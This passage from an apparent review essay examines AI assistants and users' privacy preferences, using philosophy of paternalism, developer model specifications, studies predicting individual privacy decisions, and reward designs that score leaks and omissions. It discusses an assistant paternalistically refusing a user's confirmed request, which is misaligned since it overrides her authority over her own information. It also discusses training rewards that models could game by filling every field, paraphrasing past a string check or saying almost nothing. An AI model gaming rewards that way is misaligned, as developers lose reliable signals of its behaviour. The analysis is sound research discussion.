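A neutral question leaves the decision with the user. Feinberg allows a short interruption to find out whether a choice is voluntary, so rejecting hard paternalism doesn't rule out asking once. Under Shiffrin's definition, the wording also matters. "The practice gives £10 off for a phone number. Should I add it?" describes an offer, while "Are you sure you want to share your number?" suggests that she hasn't thought about it. If she has already given an instruction, the assistant can still ask once about the discount, because she may not have known about it. Asking again at every shop would wear her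 down, as an app does when it requests her contacts every week.

Withholding the number by default is obedience if she gave the instruction. If she made only a general remark and the aim is to steer her towards a better choice, Thaler and Sunstein would call the default libertarian paternalism, because the other option stays open. It probably doesn't meet Dworkin's first condition, since she can add the number in seconds. The assistant might also leave the field blank because it doesn't know what she wants and a blank is easier to correct. Even Shiffrin's definition doesn't apply then, because the assistant is responding to its own ignorance. But the override must be easy in practice. If the assistant never mentions the discount, she has no reason to look for one.

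Refusing means the assistant won't enter the number even when the user asks. The interference is milder if she can type it herself, but Dworkin's definition of paternalism covers omissions as well as actions, and a blind user who depends on the assistant to complete the form may have no practical alternative. A temporary refusal is easier to defend if the website is impersonating the dentist, because the user doesn't intend to give her number to a fraudster.

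Suppose a user has told an assistant not to share her phone number, then says "just do it" while it is booking her an appointment. If the assistant has just told her about a discount for giving the number and asked whether to add it, she is probably saying yes. If it has asked several questions about appointment times, she may only want it to stop asking and finish the booking. Her earlier instruction then still applies, and the assistant should complete the form without the number. An assistant that treated every sign of impatience as permission would have an incentive to wear users down with questions.

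### Holding a user to her own earlier instruction

Some defenders of obedience would say that an assistant can't be paternalistic when it enforces a user's own instruction, because it is imposing her judgement and not its own. They are right as long as she has done nothing to withdraw the instruction, because she has consented and the assistant doesn't need an opinion about what is good for her.

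The claim fails once the user clearly asks for the opposite. In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), the British philosopher Derek Parfit describes a young Russian nobleman who plans to give his future estates to the peasants. He signs a document that only his wife can revoke, and makes her promise never to revoke it, even if he asks. In middle age, he asks her to revoke it. If she keeps her promise, she is loyal to the ideals he held when he was young but frustrates what he wants now.

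Few users ask to be held to their earlier decisions, as the nobleman did. If a user told the assistant last month not to share her number but now asks it to enter the number, she no longer consents to a refusal. An assistant that refuses may be applying the old instruction mechanically, in which case it is mistaken about her authority to change her mind. But if it follows the old instruction because it judges that better for her, it is being paternalistic and using her own words as an excuse.

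A developer can test for paternalism by reversing the case. Suppose a user once said, "Give my number to anyone who offers a discount, and don't ask me again," and now asks the assistant to withhold it. Hardly anyone would want the assistant to enforce the earlier instruction. If it holds people to old instructions only when those instructions protect their privacy, it is using its own view of their welfare to decide which instructions to enforce. Some of that asymmetry may be justified because disclosures are hard to undo. But this would only justify checking that a user has changed her mind before sharing her information, not refusing after she confirms that she has.

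An assistant can also be paternalistic in interpreting an instruction, for example by deciding for the user's own good that no business ever "needs" a phone number.

### Imposing privacy that people don't want

Anita Allen, a philosopher and legal scholar, argues in *Unpopular Privacy* (2011) that liberal governments may sometimes impose privacy protections on people who don't want them. She regards privacy as a foundational good that supports dignity, independence and the ability to form one's own plans. People who give up too much privacy can damage the freedom they exercise in giving it up. Liberal societies already refuse to enforce some voluntary bargains, such as contracts to become a slave, and Allen thinks similar reasoning can support some limits on giving up privacy.

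One of the laws Allen discusses, the US Children's Online Privacy Protection Act, requires many online services to get a parent's consent before collecting personal information from children under 13, even if the children are happy to share it. Few liberals object, because young children can't yet judge the consequences, so soft paternalism can justify the law. Her argument is more controversial when it applies to adults.

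A liberal can reply that adults are entitled to control their own information. Giving a dentist a phone number leaves nearly all of a person's freedom to choose again intact, whereas becoming a slave ends it. People also disagree about how much privacy a good life needs. Someone who writes openly about her depression may gain friends and a sense of purpose, and a government that stopped her to protect her dignity would be enforcing one view of dignity.

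Allen's position is more persuasive for disclosures that build up over many years or whose risks an adult can't foresee. It is hard to say that someone voluntarily accepted a risk that nobody could have described. But much of that case is again soft paternalism. Some legal limits on disclosure don't depend on paternalism. The legal scholar Scott Peppet argued in *Unraveling Privacy* (2011) that when people with good records disclose them to get better terms, others come under pressure to do the same, because silence starts to suggest a bad record. A rule against asking for the records protects people who would rather stay silent.

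Neither argument gives an assistant much authority to refuse its user. A privacy law can be debated in public and later repealed, and it binds the businesses that ask for data. An assistant's developer has no such mandate. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) gives a similar reason for having the company's models follow a chain of command. If OpenAI trained them to decide which instructions to obey based on the company's view of what is good for society, it would be judging moral questions on a very broad scale. The worry also applies to privacy, since millions of people would get one developer's opinion of how private they ought to be.

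### What asking costs

When both sharing and withholding can override the user, asking her may not solve the problem, because people approve most of what software asks them to approve. Anthropic reported in a 2026 engineering post, *Claude Code auto mode*, that users of its programming agent approve 93% of permission prompts. It gave approval fatigue as a reason for letting software make some of those decisions.

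If the agent mostly proposes sensible actions, careful users would approve most of them, so a 93% approval rate doesn't show that people have stopped reading. The figure would be worrying if users had good reason to reject, say, one action in five, because they would then be approving many bad ones. It also comes from programming, where users can often undo a change. It does show that about 13 of every 14 prompts interrupt the user without blocking an action.

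Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) suggests that experience changes how people supervise the same agent. New users let it act without approving each step in about 20% of sessions, and experienced users did so in more than 40%. But experienced users also interrupted it more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5%. They seem to have moved from approving each step to watching and stepping in. That works less well for privacy, because the agent may already have sent a message containing private information by the time the user interrupts.

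Both of the leading developers' rulebooks treat excessive questions as a fault. OpenAI (2025) warned, in an earlier version of its Model Spec, that repeated confirmations for trivial actions could lead users to confirm everything automatically. It proposed that the assistant and the user agree in advance on which tasks the assistant may pursue, which side effects are acceptable, including access to data, and when the assistant must stop and ask. For bookings, an assistant could ask the user once whether she would trade her phone number for a discount, and above what amount, so that she could consider the question properly instead of making a hurried decision each time.

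*Autonomy Matters* (2025) reports an experiment that assigned 450 people to versions of an agent that differed in how much they personalised their work and how much they could do on their own. Personalisation that ignored people's privacy preferences made them more concerned about privacy, less trusting of the agent and less willing to use it. These effects were weaker when the agent had an intermediate level of autonomy than when it had full autonomy or none, so they weren't weakest when users had the most control.

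The researchers recommend balancing the agent's autonomy with user control, and their result gives some support to having the agent ask about a few important disclosures and handle the rest itself. But they measured concern and trust, and concern can fall and trust can rise without privacy improving. In the earlier experiment on agents' drafts, many people who wanted to review messages approved details that they later rated harmful. A confirmation screen could reassure these people without helping them notice such details.

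### What Anthropic and OpenAI tell their models

*Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) describes how Anthropic wants its Claude models to behave. Under it, Claude should respect a user's right to make decisions "within their own life and purview", and give weight to her long-term flourishing without being paternalistic. If she chooses a legal but very dangerous activity, Claude may express concern but should accept that the decision is hers. It would be odd for Claude to accept that choice but refuse to enter her phone number when she asks, since sharing a number is much less dangerous.

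Other parts of the constitution bear on the dentist's form. Askell and colleagues don't want Claude to assume too much about what a user "really" wants, or to check in more than a simple task requires. They also object to Claude doing a reduced version of a task without telling the user. An assistant that silently passed up the discount would risk doing that, unless the user had asked not to be told.

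One recommendation is that Claude treat its decisions as policies by imagining 1,000 different people sending the same message. Among 1,000 users who said they cared about privacy and then asked for a dental appointment, most might happily give their phone number for £10, while a few might be hiding from someone. Entering the number for everyone would expose those few, and refusing everyone would insult the rest. The exercise favours leaving the field blank and telling the user about the offer, but it provides no way to weigh a small benefit to many people against a serious harm to a few.

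On 29 October 2026, OpenAI published a new version of its Model Spec, which describes how its models should behave. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* presents it as guidance for models that must use judgement when their instructions don't cover a situation, while remaining faithful to human intent. One of its five values is human agency, which according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) means strengthening people's ability to understand, choose and act for themselves.

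*OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes a passage from the new version of OpenAI's Model Spec warning that a model which privately decides what someone really wants risks "paternalism or worse". The model should consider how the user might respond to relevant information or more time to think, and may raise those considerations with her. OpenAI's example is an angry email she might regret sending. But the model must not treat its prediction of her eventual view "as a decision the user has already made". This rules out the strict informed-preference policy of entering the number because she would probably agree, though the assistant may tell her what she would need to know.

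An assistant is also limited in what it may conclude from a user's habits. KIberblick's *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (2026) reports that preferences inferred from context must never override explicit instructions at the same or a higher level, and that a one-off request doesn't become a lasting preference unless the user says so. When something is unclear or sensitive, or a mistake would have serious consequences, the model should state its assumption or ask. So if a user has told the assistant to withhold her phone number, months of completed phone fields can't cancel that instruction. If she says "just do it" and means the number, she has given a new instruction, which would normally replace the old one. Askell and colleagues similarly expect later instructions to take precedence in most cases, with exceptions such as a game whose rules the user set up earlier.

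OpenAI has also given users more control over side effects, which in the 2025 version included sending sensitive user data to outside tools. Mowshowitz notes that the duty to control and communicate side effects used to be a root-level rule, which users couldn't override, and is now a user-level rule, which they can override explicitly. He regrets the change, although he reports an AI model's assessment that it makes no practical difference. For privacy, the change fits the idea that a user may waive a protection that exists for her own sake. An explicit waiver is a much safer basis for dropping that protection than a guess from her past behaviour.

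The rules give less help when the user has given no instruction. A user's statement that she cares about privacy and her long record of disclosures are both evidence about her preferences, and a ban on overriding explicit instructions doesn't rank one above the other. The advice to ask about sensitive matters doesn't specify whether a phone number is sensitive enough to justify interrupting her. Askell and colleagues list individual privacy and people's autonomy among the values that Claude must weigh when they conflict, "in no particular order", so the list doesn't settle cases where protecting one means restricting the other.

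Examples could fill some of these gaps, but Mowshowitz complains that many of the new examples in the Model Spec have overdetermined answers and don't teach a model what to do in difficult cases. In one that KIberblick describes, a woman has told the model that she is pregnant, and her message to colleagues must not reveal it, which almost everyone would agree with. A harder example would be a woman who asks for privacy, tells most of her colleagues herself, and then wants a message explaining why she can't travel in March.

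## How well an assistant can learn one person's privacy preferences

When a user's instructions don't cover a disclosure, her assistant can ask her or predict what she would say. Predicting saves her the interruption, but it is a good substitute for asking only if the predictions are usually right. Researchers have started to measure their accuracy by giving an AI model information about a real person, such as a description in the person's own words or a list of earlier decisions. They count how often the model's prediction matches the person's answer to a new question.

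### Predicting app permissions from a statement

In *Can LLMs Make (Personalized) Access Control Decisions?*, Groschupp, Lain and colleagues (2025) collected privacy statements and choices from the same people, then asked them to judge an AI's decisions. The 307 participants, smartphone users in the United States and Britain, took a median of eight minutes to write their statements, which covered how comfortable they were sharing personal information, how they traded privacy against convenience, what they considered sensitive and whom they trusted.

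Each participant then decided on 52 requests from popular Android apps for access to things like their camera or location. Of these, 36 named only the app and the permission, and 16 also described a situation, such as pressing a button to phone a driver. After leaving out answers such as "not sure", the researchers had 14,682 decisions.

GPT-4o decided the same set of requests twice, with and without each person's statement. It matched 66.5% of their choices without the statement and 70.4% with it. Refusing every request would have matched about 56%. Most of the model's success therefore came from what it already knew about apps and permissions, and the statement added about four percentage points. A second model, Mistral Medium 3, gained even less from the statement.

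Individual results varied widely around these averages. With the statement, GPT-4o matched one participant's choices 22% of the time and another's 100%. The statement raised agreement by as much as 55 points for some people and lowered it by as much as 33 for others.

Groschupp and colleagues looked at the ten people whose privacy statements improved the model's score most and the ten whose statements lowered it most. People in the first group had written strong statements and acted on them. One, for example, had no real concerns about their data and granted every permission. In the second group, some had written equally strong statements but chosen the opposite, either sounding relaxed and refusing a lot or sounding cautious and granting a lot. Others had written balanced statements and made mixed choices. The statement worked worst for people whose words and choices conflicted, and an assistant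 most needs help with these people. But the score treats the person's choice as the right answer, so a model that follows a statement that conflicts with the choice is marked wrong.

The way the researchers asked for the statement made little difference. A chatbot that asked follow-up questions did no better overall than a form, and questions about phones did no better than general ones. Participants could write either attitudes or instructions, and the study didn't separate the two, so it can't show how well an assistant would follow a specific rule about a phone number.

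### Who changed their minds

While participants were making their choices, GPT-4o decided the same requests based on their statements. Each person then saw up to eight of its decisions, with its reasons, and said whether they agreed. The table shows the 1,298 ratings.

| The person's choice and the AI's | Ratings | Agreed with the AI | Disagreed | Not sure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Person allowed, AI refused | 326 | 60% | 31% | 10% |
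| Person allowed once, AI refused | 65 | 65% | 25% | 11% |
| Person refused, AI allowed | 220 | 27% | 64% | 9% |
| Both allowed, but only one of them "once" | 148 | 77% | 19% | 4% |
| Same decision | 539 | 99% | under 1% | under 1% |

People were about twice as likely to accept the AI's decision when it was stricter than theirs as when it was looser. If they had accepted its decisions simply because its explanations were persuasive, they should have accepted both kinds about equally often. The difference suggests that many people had thought less about what they allowed than about what they refused. Consistent with this, people refused only 55% of the time in the six situations where the researchers judged the request clearly unnecessary, perhaps because they trusted well-known apps.

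The asymmetry could have other explanations. The choices were hypothetical, so accepting a refusal had no consequences, whereas on a real phone the app might have stopped working. It is also easier to write a convincing reason for refusing, because you can cite a danger. The two groups of disagreements also involved different requests, and the AI may have had a better case when it refused. Groschupp and colleagues acknowledge that they can't tell whether people found the AI correct or merely persuasive. A group that reconsidered its choices without seeing an explanation would have helped. GPT-4o is also old now, and a newer model might be better at both making decisions and arguing for them.

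The researchers compared the survey with real behaviour for 184 participants who reported the settings on their own Android phones. Of the 472 active permissions on those phones, the same people allowed 77% in the survey, but only 64% of those for the camera. The researchers couldn't check refusals in the same way, because Android doesn't distinguish a permission that someone refused from one that no app ever requested.

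Groschupp and colleagues also use the ratings to estimate how often the AI was right. For requests without a described situation, it matched 71% of people's choices, and people came to agree with it in 55% of the disagreements they rated. Adding 55% of the remaining 29% gives a success rate of 87%. This reasonably estimates how many decisions people would accept after reading an explanation. But it counts persuaded users as correct predictions, so it overstates how often an assistant would be right if it acted without first explaining its decision to the user.

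The ratings are a good reason for an assistant to check a permissive habit before relying on it, but they don't justify overruling it, since nearly a third of the people who had allowed something still wanted to allow it after reading the case against doing so.

### Predicting from past decisions

Past decisions about similar disclosures seem to predict new ones much better than general attitudes do. In *Text-Based Personas for Simulating User Privacy Decisions* (2026), Fawaz, Khandelwal and colleagues had one model turn a person's survey answers into a short written profile and another use the profile to predict the person's other answers. One survey asked British adults which disclosures by a home voice assistant they would accept. Profiles based on answers about other disclosures predicted the new ones with 87% accuracy, compared with 67% for profiles based on general attitudes. In a survey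 about biometric data such as fingerprints, the figures were 63% and 50%.

Part of this advantage comes from the surveys themselves. Each person in the voice assistant survey answered well over a hundred questions of the same form, so the model was predicting answers to questions very similar to those it had seen. A model that always predicted a refusal would also have come close to the 67%, since people rejected 65% of the disclosures in another team's sample of 5,000 answers from the same survey.

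Some disclosures are easier to predict than others. The profiles were right for 50 of 54 people about sharing a thermostat's history with an entertainment service, which nearly everyone rejected. They were right for only 41 of 58 about sharing sleeping hours with a fitness service, which has a real benefit that people weigh differently. An assistant would face the second kind of case more often, because few services offer users something they want in return for data that nearly everyone would withhold.

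Fawaz and colleagues found that the most predictable people followed firm rules, such as never sharing biometric data. The hardest to predict seemed inconsistent. One would let almost everyone at home except their partner see the addresses of their taxi rides. The researchers call this boundary idiosyncratic, but someone who feared their partner or was planning a surprise would set the same one. A model that treated it as noise could make its most harmful mistake by showing the partner those addresses.

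Attitudes may stay useful for longer than records of behaviour. Fawaz and colleagues used profiles from a 2014 survey to predict the overall spread of answers in a 2023 survey. Profiles based on attitudes scored 0.81 and those based on behaviour scored 0.68, where 1 is a perfect match. These scores describe two samples of the American public, so they don't show that any one person's attitudes last. The researchers suggest building a profile from attitudes and regularly updating it with recent behaviour.

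Wu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents*, asked about 200 Americans which data an imaginary AI agent could share with tools such as a calendar or a travel site. Their system predicted each person's decisions from that person's earlier answers and the answers of similar people. Its accuracy was 67% with no history of the person's decisions, and about 11 percentage points higher with decisions from one to four earlier tasks. Overall accuracy was 85%, or 94% when the system answered only the cases it was confident about. An assistant that learns from a user's past decisions can also learn the user's mistakes.

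But participants often shared more than the task required. When they wrongly thought a piece of data was necessary, they agreed to share it 78% of the time. Wu and colleagues scored their system on how well it reproduced people's decisions, so copying such a mistake counted as a success.

### Nine versions of the same disclosure

A person who doesn't mind a friend mentioning her illness may still object to the friend naming the diagnosis. In *CIDER*, Guo, Xu and colleagues (2026) tested whether models can predict where individuals draw such lines. They took 60 scenarios from PrivacyLens, each of which breaks a privacy norm, and wrote nine versions of each disclosure by combining three levels of detail with three levels of identifiability. For example, if a coach tells a close friend about an athlete's medical problem, the vaguest version might say only that someone on the team is unwell,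 while the fullest would give the athlete's name and diagnosis.

The 169 participants each judged all nine versions in eight to ten scenarios, saying whether they would be comfortable with the disclosure. Some answered as the sender, some as the person the information was about and some as the recipient. They accepted the vaguest, most anonymous version 74% of the time and the most detailed, identifiable one 29% of the time. Across all versions, about half the answers were yes.

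The researchers then gave 12 models one person's answers for up to six scenarios and asked them to predict the same person's nine answers in a new one. The table shows how accurate the two best models and the weakest were when given six past scenarios. For the second column, the researchers gave the models only lists of yes and no answers, without saying what the person had been judging.

| Model | No history | Yes and no only | With levels of detail and identifiability | With the full text |
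|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 61.9% | 65.9% | 68.7% | 72.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 60.6% | 66.6% | 69.4% | 72.0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 54.3% | 51.9% | 58.5% | 57.8% |

More than a third of GPT-5.4's improvement came from learning how often the person says yes. The rest needed the levels or the text, and the weakest model did slightly worse with the text than with the levels alone. This creates a privacy difficulty because small models are the ones that can run on a user's own phone, while the best predictions may require sending her history to a company's servers.

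Six scenarios contain 54 answers, which is more than most users would put up with when setting up an assistant. But GPT-5.4 reached about 65% with one scenario and 71% with four, so a short set of questions would provide most of the benefit.

Higher accuracy sometimes came with more mistakes of one kind. For vague, anonymous versions, a person's history usually reduced wrongly predicted refusals but increased wrongly predicted acceptances, so an assistant acting on those predictions would make fewer omissions but leak more. For detailed, identifiable versions, the history often reduced wrongly predicted acceptances, but many models then wrongly predicted more refusals. Only Claude Sonnet 4.6 reduced both errors for all nine versions. A developer who looked only at average accuracy could therefore replace a general model with a personalised one that leaks more.

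An assistant can mispredict a user's preference and still act correctly. In the coach scenario, GPT-5.4 predicted that one participant, answering as the sender, would reject all nine versions, because that person had been strict about professional confidentiality before. The participant accepted all nine. Guo and colleagues count this as an error in which norms override the individual's preference, and the prediction was wrong. But an assistant would still be right not to pass on the athlete's diagnosis, because the coach's comfort with sharing it doesn't mean the athlete has consented.

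### Knowing when to ask

An assistant could avoid many mistakes by deciding only the clear cases and asking the user about the rest. Groschupp and colleagues tested this with GPT-4o, measuring its confidence by the probability it assigned to its own answer. The model could allow a request only when it was completely confident, but could refuse one when it was at least 50% confident. It decided 64% of requests on its own and never allowed anything the user had refused. However, in about 30% of its decisions, it refused something the user had allowed.

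GPT-4o refused about 64% of all requests anyway, so judging by the study's error rates, the rule probably let it make every refusal alone and sent every approval to the user. That is safe, but GPT-4o was right about 70% of the time, no more often than when it decided everything. Confidence scores also aren't always available or meaningful. GPT-4o was more confident on requests where more people agreed with its decision, but GPT-4.1's confidence showed no such relationship, and GPT-5 didn't provide a score.

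Flemings, Fawaz and colleagues (2025), in *Personalizing Agent Privacy Decisions via Logical Entailment*, propose ARIEL, a method that asks the user whenever their past decisions don't settle a new request. A language model first ranks kinds of data from least to most sensitive and recipients from most to least trusted, using the user's past decisions and, where those give no guidance, general norms. It ranks senders and the purposes and conditions of sharing in the same way. ARIEL then looks for past requests that differ from the new one in at most one of these respects, and applies two rules.

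- If the user approved a request that was at least as risky, approve this one.
- If she refused a request that was no riskier, refuse this one.

Suppose a user let her dentist have her full date of birth for a booking. ARIEL would let the same dentist have her year of birth for the same purpose. If she had instead refused to share the year, ARIEL would refuse to share the full date. When relevant past decisions conflict, ARIEL follows the majority. If there is a tie or no relevant decision, it asks her.

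Flemings and colleagues tested ARIEL on two surveys, giving it 60 past decisions per person. They emphasise the F1 score for approvals, which combines the share of the system's approvals that were right with the share of the person's approvals that it found. On a survey about student records, ARIEL with GPT-5 scored 84.8 out of 100. GPT-5 scored 74.4 when it was given the past decisions directly and had an "unsure" option. The researchers describe the difference as a 40.6% reduction in error.

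However, the two scores cover different sets of requests. ARIEL decided only 1,603 of the 3,020 requests, while GPT-5 reading the decisions directly said it was unsure about just 59. On the 1,603 that ARIEL decided, GPT-5 without the rules scored 82.0, so the rules added less than three points. Most of the improvement came from leaving out the hard cases. Leaving them out is still valuable, because an assistant needs to recognise the decisions it can't make, and GPT-5 was poor at this even when allowed to abstain.

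The user can also trace each decision to something she said before. But leaving 47% of requests to her would be tiresome, although the figure was only 24% on the voice assistant survey. With 20 past decisions instead of 60, ARIEL remained fairly accurate but settled far fewer requests.

The ranking is the weakest part of the method. In a sample of 20 errors, half came from rankings the model built on too little evidence, for example when housemates appeared only once in someone's history. Another five came from people who contradicted themselves. One person wouldn't share bank details with a finance service that would use them to make transactions, but would share them with the same service for no stated purpose. ARIEL can't distinguish such a slip from a change of mind.

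### Simulating people from a description

Several studies in 2026 tested whether a model can predict someone's privacy decisions without seeing any similar ones. If it could, an assistant would need only a short profile of a new user. *PRIVACYSIM* (Flemings and Annavaram, 2026) gave nine models profiles of 1,000 people from five published studies. The profiles covered age and education, experience with AI, or stated attitudes to privacy, alone and in combination. The highest accuracy across all five studies was 40.4%, only about four points more than the same model achieved with no profile, and larger models or longer reasoning barely helped. Most answers were on four- or five-point scales and had to match exactly, so this figure isn't comparable with the 72% for yes-or-no answers in *CIDER*.

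Stated attitudes alone were often slightly worse predictors than experience with AI. Flemings and Annavaram attribute this to the privacy paradox, but the differences are too small to give that explanation much support. For one model, experience gave 39.3% and attitudes 38.6%, and for another, attitudes did better. The more useful finding is that heavy users of AI were the hardest to predict, perhaps because the models treated heavy use as a sign that someone is happy to share data with AI. If so, an assistant would be most likely to misjudge the preferences of its most frequent users.

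*PrivacyReasoner* (2026) reports better predictions than its baselines after building a structured memory of each person's privacy concerns. It works mainly from text and doesn't include behaviour, so it can't show what an assistant should do when a person's behaviour conflicts with their stated values.

Models aren't reliable at imitating whole populations either. *How Well Can LLM Agents Simulate End-User Security and Privacy Attitudes* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) compared simulated people with the results of 15 studies of real people, including the gift card experiment at the mall. The twelve models' average scores ranged from 50 to 64 out of 100, and GPT-4.1 scored ten points lower than its smaller version. On the tests of behaviour, the median score was 51.5, where 50 means the simulated people didn't react at all to a change that had affected real people.

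In a test based on a website that asked for personal details, some simulated people had profiles describing their general outlook on security and privacy. Nearly all of them gave false information whether or not the site linked to a privacy policy, although the link had made a difference to real people. An assistant could similarly misread a user's statement "I value my privacy" as a reason to distrust everyone equally.

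### Choosing between a statement, a record and a question

Most of the "past decisions" in these studies were answers to questions about imaginary disclosures. The studies therefore show that a person's judgement about one specific disclosure predicts their judgements about similar ones well, and that their general attitude predicts them poorly. They don't show that behaviour is a better guide than words. None of the studies tested a specific instruction, such as "Do not give shops my phone number", against a record of what the person did. The assistant doesn't need to predict the person's preference when an instruction clearly covers the case.

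A general statement is most useful before the assistant has any record, and for people with strong, consistent views. A developer could identify those people by asking each new user for a statement and then for decisions on a few test cases. If the two conflict, the assistant should show the user, as Fawaz and colleagues suggest, and let her resolve it. Adding the decisions to the statement may not help. When Groschupp and colleagues gave GPT-4o eight of each person's decisions along with the statement, agreement fell by about a point, and the model mostly became more cautious.

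A record of a user's past privacy decisions is the best evidence of her preferences once it contains several recent decisions similar to the new one, provided she understood what she was deciding.

For the remaining cases, whether to ask depends on how uncertain the assistant is and how much is at stake. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a leak does the user 6 units of harm, an omission does 2, and the annoyance of a question does 1. If p is the chance that she minds the disclosure, the expected harm is 6p from sharing and 2(1 − p) from withholding. Asking does the least harm when p is between about 17% and 50%, assuming she reads the question. Below that range the assistant should share, and above it the assistant should withhold. A better prediction therefore saves a question only if it moves p out of that range. If a question did more than 1.5 units of harm, it would never be worth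 asking.

When the assistant does ask the user about a preference, it should withhold any recommendation until she has answered. GPT-4o's explanations may have moved many people towards its own decision, and if an assistant gave its view first, the user's answer would partly reflect the assistant's influence.

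## Training and testing an assistant on the trade-off

An assistant can correctly predict that its user would mind sharing a piece of information and still share it, because its behaviour also depends on what its developer rewarded in training. In a common method, a language model writes several responses to the same request, software scores them, and training makes the high-scoring responses more likely. If the score ignores whether the model enters unnecessary phone numbers on forms, this training does not teach it to leave them out.

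### Rewards for approval and completion

The easiest thing to reward is the user's immediate approval, such as sending a draft unchanged. In Zhang, Guo and Li's experiment on agents' drafts, a developer who trained on users' approvals would have rewarded a disclosure in more than half of cases that the user later considered harmful. The share would be lower in ordinary use, where fewer drafts leak private information, but the error would still favour sharing, because users see a discount at once, while the sales calls start after the developer has recorded the reward.

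Rewarding completed tasks has a similar effect. A booking site may reject a form with a blank field but won't reject one for including an optional phone number, so an assistant rewarded only for finishing the booking does best by filling in every field.

In *Privacy Collapse*, Goel, Emde and colleagues (2026) tested a related kind of training. They generated 3,000 office requests, such as scheduling a meeting, with two equally useful replies to each. In the cautious replies, the assistant asked before using information from the user's emails or files. In the proactive replies, it used whatever was relevant without asking. Neither kind contained a privacy violation. The researchers then trained copies of six models to imitate one kind or the other.

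The models that imitated the proactive replies became much worse at choosing the appropriate action in PrivacyLens, the collection of tasks involving private information. Their accuracy fell by an average of 70% relative to its starting level, and by 98% for GPT-4o-mini. The models that had learned to ask lost less than 1.5%, so training in itself did not cause the drop. This is only indirect evidence about rewards because the models learned by imitating examples. All six models are also now old. But the results suggest that a model can pick up a general habit of using any information it can access, even from examples in which doing so was harmless.

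When Goel and colleagues trained two models on empathetic conversations or customer support exchanges, accuracy on PrivacyLens fell by 17% to 24%. A developer could easily miss this loss, because the models' scores on a test of harmful requests changed by at most 2% and their general knowledge held steady or improved.

### Scoring leaks and omissions together

Penalising only leaks leads an assistant to withhold information the task needs, because an assistant that shares nothing can't leak. In *Contextual Integrity in LLMs via Reasoning and Reinforcement Learning*, Lan, Inan and colleagues (2025) therefore score both errors. Each training task in their method, CI-RL, has one list of strings the response should contain and another of strings it should not. The score is the share of required strings present minus the share of restricted strings present, or −1 if the response has the wrong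 format.

Suppose the required strings for a dentist booking are the user's name, email address and preferred time, and the restricted ones are her phone number and date of birth.

| What the assistant enters | Rewarding completion only | Penalising leaks only | CI-RL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everything | 1 | −1 | 0 |
| Required details and phone number | 1 | −0.5 | 0.5 |
| Required details only | 1 | 0 | 1 |
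| Name and email address only | 0.67 | 0 | 0.67 |
| Nothing | 0 | 0 | 0 |

If the score rewards only completion, a form with every field filled in does as well as the correct one, so an assistant should fill in any field it isn't sure is required. It should leave that field empty if the score only penalises leaks, because a blank form then does as well as the correct one. CI-RL gives the correct form the highest score, but its penalty for a leak depends on the number of items on the restricted list, not on how sensitive the leaked item is. Leaking the phone number loses half a point because the list has two items. On a list of ten, leaking either a phone number or a psychiatric diagnosis would lose a tenth of a point.

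Lan (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning for Scalable and Trustworthy Intelligent Systems*, gives results for six small models trained on 590 examples written by GPT-4. The share of responses that contained every required string and no restricted ones rose from 24.5% to 73.4% for a Mistral model and from 37.5% to 50.0% for the largest Qwen model. The test set was small, with reportedly 73 examples, but most of the percentages only correspond to whole numbers of responses if the total was 64, or 49 for Mistral before training. The Mistral scores before and after training may therefore not be directly comparable.

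Matching strings is also a crude way to detect a disclosure. *PrivacyAlign* (Tamber, Puri and colleagues, 2026) checked CI-RL's 729 examples and found 28 in which the same string was both required and restricted. In a hotel booking, for instance, the response had to both mention "250 attendees" and leave it out. About a tenth of the restricted strings had four characters or fewer, such as "john", so an innocent sentence could trigger the penalty. A model can also avoid the penalty by paraphrasing, as in "She's expecting in June", which reveals a pregnancy without using the word.

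*Indistinguishable Agents* (2026) reports that agents leak private details through vaguer wording, and that an AI judge looking for disclosures misses these leaks. It proposes training an agent in pairs of simulated worlds that differ only in a user's private details, and scoring it by how well an observer of its actions can tell the two worlds apart. If an assistant asks a dentist about X-rays only in the world where the user is pregnant, the observer can guess the pregnancy. But a dentist may need to know about a pregnancy, so somebody still has to decide which facts the assistant should hide from whom.

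### Rewards that draw on people's reasons

Tamber and colleagues based their own training on human judgements. Three AI models invented scenarios in which an agent searches material such as emails and calendars before sending a message or publishing a post. The researchers kept only scenarios in which an agent leaked something, so leak rates on this dataset don't show how often agents leak in ordinary work.

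They then showed people pairs of responses to the same request. Participants marked whether each response leaked sensitive information and whether it omitted something relevant. They also chose the better response and explained why. In total, 599 people gave 3,516 annotations of 1,350 pairs. In one scenario, an aid worker wants to send a logistics officer a list of households that need rations, with family sizes and registration numbers. One response sent exactly that, while the other added the children's malnutrition measurements. An annotator marked the measurements as a leak and said that the shorter response completed the task without them.

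The table shows how often two people gave the same answer. Kappa measures agreement beyond chance, with a maximum of 1. The chance figures can be calculated from the other two columns.

| Judgement | Same answer | Expected by chance | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which response is better | 78.1% | about 44% | 0.61 |
| Whether a response leaks | 78.4% | about 51% | 0.56 |
| Whether a response omits something | 75.8% | about 72% | 0.12 |

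Annotators agreed moderately well about leaks but hardly better than chance about omissions, the error that a privacy penalty tends to encourage. Tamber and colleagues attribute this mostly to how rarely annotators marked omissions (only 16.5% of responses). But the annotators also didn't see the emails and calendars that the agent had read, so they could spot an omission mainly when the other response included the missing detail.

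The researchers turned these annotations into a reward in two ways. The first method gives an AI judge people's annotations of the original pair, including their reasons. The model in training writes four new responses to the same request, the judge compares every pair in both orders on a scale from −2 to +2, and each response's reward is its average margin over the other three. Because the annotations include people's reasons for objecting to the malnutrition measurements, the judge can penalise a paraphrase of them. The second method trains a separate reward model on the preferences and leak labels from the whole dataset, without the reasons or the omission labels. Both methods penalise very short responses, because the model might otherwise learn to say almost nothing.

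The table compares both rewards with CI-RL on 200 test scenarios, for two of the three small models that the researchers trained.

| Model and reward | Leaked | Omitted something | Did neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nemotron-3-Nano-4B, before training | 56.1% | 53.4% | 19.1% |
| CI-RL | 38.3% | 61.5% | 21.9% |
| Trained reward model | 27.8% | 62.4% | 26.1% |
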